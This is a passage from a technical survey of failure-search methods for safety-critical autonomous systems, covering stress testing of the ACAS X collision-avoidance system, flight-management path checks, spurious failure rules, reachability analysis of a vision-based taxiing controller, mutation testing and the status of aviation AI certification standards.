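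The three-aircraft tests revealed a fault in how the rules interact. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, so that one climbs and the other descends. With three aircraft, A may be told to climb while B descends, B to climb while C descends, and C to climb while A descends. Each plan works for its pair, but every aircraft has been told both to climb and to descend. Normally only one aircraft gets conflicting messages, and it stays level while the others go around it. In the failures that the search found, all three received the same instruction, followed it and met at the same height. The search found this fault without using any information about the coordination rules, but the developers already knew about it and were working on it for both TCAS and ACAS X.

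#### The version for small drones

A later version of ACAS X is for small drones that fly out of their operator's sight. Lipkis, Lee and colleagues, in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs*, tested a prototype with smaller limits of 50 feet horizontally and 15 feet vertically. They replaced the tree search with a trained neural network, which made the search much more effective. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, report that the trained adversary caused a failure in 97 per cent of runs. It controlled the drones' turning, vertical speed and acceleration, and each drone followed its instructions after one second.

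Neither the 97 per cent hit rate nor the likelihoods from adaptive stress testing are a good measure of risk. One of the two-aircraft failures had a probability density of $5.3 \times 10^{-18}$, but that figure describes one exact sequence of manoeuvres and leaves out the many similar sequences that would also end in a near collision. Lipkis and Agogino warn that people can easily mistake such numbers for evidence of very low risk.

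Lipkis and Agogino use the failures as a starting point for importance sampling. They draw new disturbances from a mixture of the normal distribution and a copy of it shifted towards the failure, then weight the results to correct for the shift. In a simple runway example where the true failure probability is about $4.0 \times 10^{-13}$, they estimated $3.3 \times 10^{-13}$ with a standard error of $1.4 \times 10^{-13}$. This took about ten million runs, whereas plain sampling would produce one failure in about 2.5 trillion runs on average. The example is far simpler than ACAS X, and they note that the method tends to underestimate the risk if it concentrates on one kind of failure.

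### Searching for cases where the new system does worse

Some near collisions are unavoidable, so a list of ACAS X failures doesn't show which ones a better system would have prevented. Differential stress testing, the two-simulator method mentioned earlier, looks for encounters in which ACAS X fails and TCAS does not. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, in *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, gave the adversary this total reward:

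$$R = v_1 - v_2 + \sum_t \big(\log p_{1,t} + \log p_{2,t}\big)$$

Here $v_1$ is a fixed bonus if ACAS X fails and minus the miss distance if it doesn't, and $v_2$ is the same for TCAS. The last term favours likely disturbances in both simulators. Suppose the bonus is 1,000. If ACAS X fails and TCAS keeps the aircraft 2,000 feet apart, $v_1 - v_2$ is 3,000. If both fail, the difference is zero. If neither fails and the miss distances are 600 feet with ACAS X and 900 with TCAS, the difference is 300, which still guides the search towards encounters where ACAS X does worse than TCAS.

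Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 starting situations for three hours each, almost a year of computing on one processor. They checked the ten best runs from each search. Only 28 of these 27,000 runs contained a near collision while ACAS X was in use, all from ten starting situations.

The examples point to a trade-off in the design of ACAS X, which waits longer than TCAS before alerting pilots. This avoids many unnecessary alerts but leaves less time to react when an encounter changes quickly. In one case, two aircraft turned towards each other, and ACAS X instructed the pilots to cross in altitude only nine seconds before the near collision. The reaction delay left four seconds, in which each aircraft could have moved only about 60 feet vertically from level flight. TCAS alerted both pilots earlier in the same encounter, and the aircraft passed safely. In another case, each aircraft was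 moving vertically towards the other at more than 70 feet per second. With TCAS, which gave no instruction, they missed each other, while the instructions from ACAS X led to a near collision.

Lee and colleagues judged all these situations to be very rare in practice, and they did not search for the opposite case, in which TCAS fails and ACAS X succeeds. The results therefore don't show that TCAS is safer overall, but the designers can weigh these specific encounters against the benefit of fewer alerts.

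A success with TCAS does not fully prove that ACAS X could have avoided the near collision. Both simulators use the same random seeds, so the pilots do the same things at first. Once the two systems give different instructions, the same seeds can produce different manoeuvres, and TCAS may then have had an easier encounter. Replaying the TCAS instructions against the manoeuvres from the ACAS X run would help to show whether TCAS succeeded because of its instructions or because the encounter was easier.

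The reward also penalised runs in which a pilot accelerated hard against an instruction, because the ACAS X team already knew that this could cause a near collision. This saved effort, but Lipkis and colleagues point out that using expert knowledge to steer tests can conflict with independent testing, which is meant to find unexpected problems. Penalising a well-understood failure seems a reasonable compromise if the testers report the penalty, because the search can still find other failures.

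### Flight planning

An aircraft's flight management system turns a list of waypoints into a path of straight lines and arcs for the autopilot to follow. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested the component that calculates this path in a commercial system that was still in development.

They didn't need to know the correct path, because each arc has to agree with itself. If an arc has radius $r$ and turns through an angle $\alpha$ in radians, its length must be $\alpha r$. A run failed if the length in the software's output, $\beta$, differed from this by more than 10 feet:

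$$|\beta - \alpha r| > 10\text{ ft}$$

For example, an arc with a radius of 10,000 feet and an angle of 0.5 radians should be 5,000 feet long. An output of 5,008 feet passes, but one of 5,020 feet fails. A path can pass this check and still lead to the wrong place.

Each test was a flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles with 12 waypoints. The search chose the distance and direction from each waypoint to the next, along with the wind. Experts had set the distribution of the waypoints, and weather data supplied that of the wind. The software calculates the whole path at once, so Moss and colleagues adapted adaptive stress testing to run it only after choosing all the waypoints. Each method had 5,000 runs:

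| Method | Failures | Run with the first failure |
|---|---|---|
| Routes from a navigation database | 0 | none |
| Random waypoints | 5 | 128 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | 249 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 4,394 | 61 |

The developers' usual method, testing routes from the navigation database, found no failures. By the $3/n$ rule, this puts the failure rate on such routes below about 0.06 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, if the sample is representative. The cross-entropy method started from waypoints that were usually about a mile apart, rather than 50 miles, and the failures it found were extremely unlikely under the original distribution.

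The 4,394 failures represent a smaller number of distinct faults, because the search kept varying the failures it had already found. Many came from two identical waypoints in a row, which a simple check on the flight plan could reject. Only adaptive stress testing found a less obvious kind, which a filter for duplicates would miss because the waypoints were close together but not identical. In one example they were 486 feet apart, and the calculated arc ran about three nautical miles past its intended end.

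Moss and colleagues passed the failures to the developers, who could investigate them before the system went into service. The tests supplement the requirement-based tests needed for certification. They covered only the path calculation, so the developers would have to run the failures through the full flight management system, including the guidance software and the aircraft's motion, to find out whether a wrong arc would send an aircraft off course.

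### What carries over from learned systems

Adaptive stress testing works the same way on a lookup table, handwritten code or a neural network, because the adversary needs only the likelihood of each disturbance, the distance from failure and whether the system failed. The problems with interpreting hit rates and counting near-identical failures also apply to rule-based systems.

Validating inputs is easier in some respects than it is for generated images, because a list of permitted values can replace human assessors. However, checking against the list doesn't show whether a whole patient record is plausible. Searches that improve an input in small steps still work for aircraft positions and speeds, but not for medical codes. A rule engine's results can jump suddenly, so a decision tree should be a better surrogate for it than a Gaussian process.

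Rule coverage has no direct equivalent in a neural network, which has no list of rules to check. Mistakes in GURI's rules are also easier to fix than late alerts from ACAS X. If a test exposes a mistake in one of GURI's rules, medical staff can correct that rule and rerun the saved tests to see what else changed. Making ACAS X alert earlier in one kind of encounter could bring back unnecessary alerts in many others.

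## What the tests contribute to verifying perception and control

A failed test can have three kinds of cause. Suppose a search finds a test in which the hospital delivery robot hits a wall. The robot may have misjudged the distance, and engineers then have to repair it. The test may have put the robot on a ramp steeper than any in the hospital, in which case the tester should narrow the range of inputs. Or the simulator may have let the wheels slip on a dry floor, and the robot has no fault. Running the test in another simulator or on the real robot can expose a simulator error, as described earlier. Inputs outside the intended use are harder to recognise, because there is often no complete description of the intended use.

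### Spurious failures

In *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023) call a failure *spurious* if the test input breaks an assumption about the conditions in which the system has to work. One of their examples is an autopilot that must reach a chosen altitude within 500 seconds in calm air. Some tests hold the aircraft's nose down and the throttle almost closed, so nobody should expect the aircraft to climb.

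Their method learns rules that describe such inputs:

1. Spend half the time budget on random tests. If failures are much rarer than passes, or the reverse, create more tests of the rarer kind by picking points between existing ones, and run those too.
2. Train several surrogates to predict the robustness score, and use whichever is currently the most accurate.
3. Predict the scores of new inputs. If a score is further from zero than the surrogate's usual error, accept the predicted verdict. Otherwise run the test and retrain the surrogates.
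4. Train a rule learner on all the results. Its rules have the form "if these inputs lie in these ranges, the test fails".
5. Keep the rules for which every matching test failed, drop any that another rule already implies, and have an expert check the rest.

One autopilot rule predicts a failure if the pitch control stays at −28 or lower and the throttle at 0.1 or lower for the first 300 seconds. The handbook for the simulated aircraft, a De Havilland Beaver, confirms that the pilot has to open the throttle far enough and that the aircraft can't climb with its nose pointing down.

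Across 16 combinations of system and requirement, the learned models classified 83 per cent of new tests correctly. They recognised 88 per cent of the failures, but 28 per cent of the tests they predicted to fail actually passed. Discarding every test predicted to fail would lose many tests that would pass, which is a reason to use only the rules that have made no errors.

There were 56 such rules for the autopilot. According to the handbook, 47 describe spurious failures. The other nine may describe real faults. There were seven rules for a second system, which divides a router's bandwidth among eight classes of traffic, and a network engineer with more than 25 years of experience approved them all. Six were close to limits the engineer already knew. The seventh predicts poor quality when three classes together use more than 75 per cent of their combined maximum. The engineer, who could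 not have estimated that limit, checked the source code and found that it gives those three classes priority over the others.

Even if every test that matches a rule fails, the rule may not describe spurious failures, because a serious fault can also make every test in some region fail. The expert has to check which is the case, and that check depends on good documentation. Jodat and colleagues also point out that a system still needs protection against invalid inputs, which a pilot's mistake or a broken sensor can cause. The rule about the nose and the throttle could become a cockpit warning.

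None of the 47 confirmed rules could be learned from the first half of the testing time alone, which Jodat and colleagues treat as evidence in favour of the surrogates. But they compared half the testing time with all of it, so more random tests might have revealed some of the same rules. Jodat (2026) later reports in a thesis, *Advancing Cyber-Physical Systems Testing with Machine Learning*, that learned explanations of this kind change little when the simulator's verdicts are flaky.

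### Finding the faulty part

Once a failure looks real, engineers need to know which part of the system caused it. Driving software usually has separate modules for perception, predicting what other road users will do, planning and control. MoDitector, a 2025 testing tool, generates scenarios in which the whole system fails and relates those failures to errors in individual modules.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, did something similar for agents that follow written directions through a building. Their tool, CanTest, divides an agent into four capabilities and gives each its own oracle:

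- *Perception*: do the objects the agent reports match those that a separate image-labelling model finds in the same view?
- *Memory*: does the agent's account of what it has seen match the record of the run?
- *Planning*: how closely does the planned route follow that of an expert program with a full map?
- *Decision*: does the agent take the step that its own plan calls for?

An error in one capability often causes errors in the others. For example, an agent that overlooks a green door will also remember the corridor wrongly and plan a bad route. CanTest therefore assigns each failed run to a single decisive error. It also uses these results to choose which directions to vary next, changing some slightly and others more.

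The table shows how many failures CanTest assigned to each capability in three agents. The figures in brackets are for VLATest, the random scene generator described earlier, which Chen and colleagues equipped with the same oracles.

| Capability | ApexNav | MGDM | Mem2Ego |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 72.2 (51.8) | 74.7 (56.4) | 61.4 (50.1) |
| Memory | 66.3 (54.1) | 56.1 (50.4) | 42.8 (26.9) |
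| Planning | 52.5 (45.1) | 49.3 (41.1) | 66.1 (39.7) |
| Decision | 59.5 (52.1) | 64.7 (50.4) | 63.4 (58.1) |

CanTest found 23 to 34 per cent more failures in total than VLATest. The developers of Mem2Ego might start with planning, and those of the other systems with perception. However, because the search rewards capability errors, it doesn't show how often each error would cause problems in use.

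Chen and colleagues checked the oracles by using them to repair the failed runs, and 81 to 97 per cent of the repairs worked. This is weaker evidence about causes than it appears, because an agent given the expert's route will probably arrive even if its original mistake was to overlook a door. A successful repair of the planning therefore doesn't prove that planning was at fault. A better test would be to repair a different capability in the same run and compare the results. The method also needs access to the agent's intermediate outputs, which a single network that turns images directly into actions may not have.

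Sometimes no single module is the right place for a repair. Shin (2026), in *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, describes a car whose perception module mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow because of glare, and whose planner has a rule that allows driving through shadows. More training might improve the perception but will never make it perfect. A safer design would pass the uncertainty to the planner, which could slow down whenever the classification is doubtful.

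### Working backwards from a failure

*Reachability analysis* works backwards from the unsafe states to find the earlier states that lead to them, whereas all the searches so far run the system forwards and record the outcome. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) applies it to a simulated Cessna taxiing along a runway at 5 metres per second. A neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline, and a simple formula converts these estimates into steering commands. The aircraft fails if it gets 10 metres or more from the centreline.

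Let $l(x)$ be the distance from state $x$ to the nearest unsafe state, negative if $x$ is itself unsafe. Each starting state then has a value, which is the lowest $l$ on the run that begins there:

$$V(x) = \min_{t}\; l\big(x_t\big), \qquad x_0 = x$$

This is the robustness score for "always stay out of the unsafe states". The advantage of working backwards is that nobody has to simulate each run to the end. If $x'$ is the state a short moment after $x$, then

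$$V(x) = \min\big(l(x),\, V(x')\big)$$

Suppose the aircraft is 3 metres from the edge of the safe area and its next state has a value of −1. Its present state then also has a value of −1, because the aircraft will leave the safe area. The computer starts with $V = l$ everywhere and repeats this update until it has covered the chosen length of time. The states whose final value is zero or below form the *backward reachable tube*, the set of starting states from which the aircraft will fail.

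Chakraborty and Bansal did this on a grid of 101 positions across the runway, 101 along it and 101 headings, about a million states. The simulator rendered one image for each state, and the network's response to that image gave the steering there. (They solved a continuous version of the update, but the idea is the same.)

The tube was unusually large for aircraft starting 110 metres along the runway, on the right-hand side and pointing outwards. The network had mistaken a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline. When Chakraborty and Bansal covered the marking in the images, the aircraft taxied correctly. It also taxied correctly from these starting points at night, when the marking was too dark to see. From other starting points, however, the darkness hid the real centreline and the aircraft left the runway.

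They also computed the tube for a hypothetical network that always estimates the position correctly. Starting states in that smaller tube are unsafe even with perfect vision, so only the remaining unsafe states can be attributed to the real network's errors. This comparison is another way to locate a fault, and it needs no oracle for individual images.

The whole analysis took about 6.5 hours, while simulating a run from every state on the grid would have taken an estimated 67.5 days. That comparison is fair if the goal is a complete map, but random testing did well at finding a single failure. It found the runway-marking problem after 145 simulations on average, or less than 15 minutes at six seconds each.

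Reachability analysis can treat the network as a black box, but it needs equations for how the aircraft moves and a simulator that can render the view from any state. The controller's action must also depend only on the current state, so if a network uses memory of earlier images, the state must include that memory. Each quantity added to the state multiplies the size of the grid. For an indoor robot with five quantities, Chakraborty and Bansal needed about 24 million states and 6.5 days. Adding a sixth quantity with 21 possible values would increase the time to more than four months, and including a single pedestrian walking about the room would add at least two quantities.

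The result is also approximate. The runway grid has a point every 22 centimetres across and every 1.5 metres along, so a failure that fits between the points can go undetected.

### When a search finds nothing

A proof covers every input in a region, but only for a model of the system that the verifier can handle. Closed-loop proofs work for controllers that receive a few numbers, such as position and speed. When the controller receives camera images, no equation links the machine's position to the pixels. Some researchers have replaced the camera with a generative model or a simplified geometric description, but Chakraborty and Bansal note that the result is then only as accurate as the replacement.

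Testing runs the real software but cannot guarantee that it will not fail. If 3,000 tests drawn from the operational distribution all pass, the $3/n$ rule still gives an upper bound of about 0.1 per cent on the operational failure probability. The rule does not apply to tests chosen by a search, because the search may have missed the region where the system fails. If a tester splits the 3,000 tests equally between random draws and search, only the 1,500 random draws count towards the bound, which rises to 0.2 per cent.

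A passed test of a deterministic system also covers nearby inputs if the system's robustness score is known to change by at most $L$ for each unit of change in the input. A test with score $\rho$ then guarantees a pass for every input less than $\rho/L$ away. For example, suppose a car passes a pedestrian with 4 metres to spare, and moving the pedestrian's starting point by a metre never changes that margin by more than 2 metres. Every starting point less than 2 metres from the tested one is then safe. But black-box tests can't establish $L$. They can only show that it is at least as large as the steepest change observed, and a neural network's output may change abruptly at untested inputs.

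A search that finds no failures is some evidence of safety if it would probably have found any that existed. Judging that requires checking the tests themselves.

### Coverage, mutation testing and when to stop

Most of the searches described so far stop after a set number of simulations, such as 200 in FATE-VLA or 1,500 in the falsification competition. Shin writes that researchers still have no objective rule for when it is safe to stop generating driving tests.

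Testers usually use coverage measures to judge how thorough their tests are. For ordinary code, these measure the share of statements or branches that the tests have run, which reveals little about a neural network because its behaviour comes from its training data. Neuron coverage measures how much of a network's internal activity the tests have triggered, but it is limited to one component and doesn't capture how the modules interact. Scenario coverage treats the whole car as a black box, so it can't show whether the tests have exercised the software's internal safety mechanisms.

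A tester can also measure how much of the input space the tests have reached. Moss and colleagues lay a grid of $n$ points with spacing $\delta$ over the inputs and calculate

$$C = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{\min(d_j,\delta)}{\delta}$$

where $d_j$ is the distance from point $j$ to the nearest test. If there are four points with a spacing of 1, and their nearest tests are 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 3 away, the coverage is 0.375. The runway detector's 999 tests had a coverage of 0.68.

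Higher coverage doesn't always mean better tests. On one artificial problem, evenly spaced tests had a coverage of 0.77 and gave a failure probability that was off by 58 per cent. The tests chosen by Bayesian safety validation had a coverage of only 0.64, but their estimate was off by less than 1 per cent because they clustered around the boundary of the failures.

*Mutation testing* directly measures whether the tests can detect faults. It runs the tests on faulty copies of the system, called *mutants*, like those Laaber and colleagues made of the cancer registry's rules. If every test gives the same result on a mutant as on the original, the tests would miss that kind of fault, and the tester can search for an input that exposes it.

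Evaluating tests with planted faults relies on the *coupling effect*, the idea that tests which catch simple planted faults will also catch complicated real ones. Experiments support it for ordinary software, but Shin notes that nobody has established it for driving systems, where accidents often come from interactions between modules.

Shin proposes to plant the faults in the messages between modules instead of in the code. A mutant might delete the car in front from the perception module's output between the second and third second of a run. Hazard analysis would supply the list of faults, so that each represents something dangerous that could happen. A test *weakly kills* a mutant if the steering or throttle changes but the outcome is no less safe. It *strongly kills* a mutant if the mutant breaks a safety requirement that the original system met. If no test changes the car's control at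 all, Shin would treat the mutant as harmless. The test suite is good enough once it has strongly killed all the other mutants.

Testers could use this rule to decide when to stop, but the proposal comes without experiments, and two problems look serious. First, a small or repetitive set of tests will leave many mutants with no visible effect, and testers applying the rule would then dismiss them as harmless. Weak tests could therefore pass more easily than strong ones. Second, as Shin acknowledges, simulators vary between runs. All 220 of the CARLA scenarios that Osikowicz and colleagues repeated diverged without any planted fault, so almost every mutant would seem to change the car's control. Repeated runs and a statistical comparison could separate the mutants' effects from this variation, but running 100 mutants ten times on each of 220 scenarios, at five minutes per run, would take about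 two years on one machine.

### What aviation regulators accept

Aircraft makers already have standards for proving that conventional software does what its requirements specify. According to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026), these standards are hard to apply to machine-learning systems because a system's behaviour depends on its training data, and engineers may not be able to derive that behaviour step by step from requirements.

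The main new standard, ARP6983/ED-324, is still unfinished. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write technical standards for aviation, has worked on it since 2019. An August 2025 presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026.

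The first version will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed afterwards, according to The Air Current. Keeping the model fixed helps failure search, because test results stay relevant until someone retrains the model. But the first version excludes agents trained by reinforcement learning, including the parking and driving agents that INDAGO and DreamTest tested. EUROCAE plans a separate report on reinforcement learning for June 2027.

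European rules are also still proposals. EASA published its first draft specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, and AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) describes them as the first part of a two-stage proposal. In June 2026, EASA published a draft of wider technical guidance, which it says also covers reinforcement learning and symbolic AI.

EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants whether their evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions" and how it connects to the safety assessment. Failure search is well suited to finding abnormal and edge cases, while random samples from the operational distribution are better evidence about normal use. A list of failures alone does not establish the connection to the safety assessment, because it includes neither their frequency nor their consequences.

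EASA also distinguishes between AI-based tools whose output someone fully checks and tools whose output people rely on unchecked. Only the second kind would normally need formal qualification. For a search that uses a surrogate, this seems to mean that the failures it finds can be accepted without special trust in the tool, because anyone can rerun them. A claim, based on the surrogate, that a region is safe would require much more trust.

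In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still handles much of this case by case. In its *Q1 2026 Small Airplane Issues List* (2026), the agency tells applicants to consult it before proposing an autopilot that adapts its own behaviour, or a system that monitors another and takes over if necessary. The FAA was still drafting policy on both in March 2026. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a 2021–2024 project, calls for new standards and certification processes designed for AI.

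The work on the runway detector shows how a failure search can be used in this process before the standards are ready. In 2023, Moss and colleagues, two of whom worked for the aircraft company Xwing, wrote that they were using Bayesian safety validation to "supplement" the FAA certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft. They used it in addition to the procedures of DO-178C, the established standard for airborne software. The method estimates how often the detector fails over a range of landing approaches, which tests of individual requirements don't do.

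The paper by Moss and colleagues is evidence that an applicant found the method useful, but it reports no decision by the FAA, so it is not evidence that a regulator accepted a simulated failure probability as proof of safety. To check the simulator, they suggest flying some of the tested approaches that are safe to fly and comparing the detector's results in the air with those in simulation.
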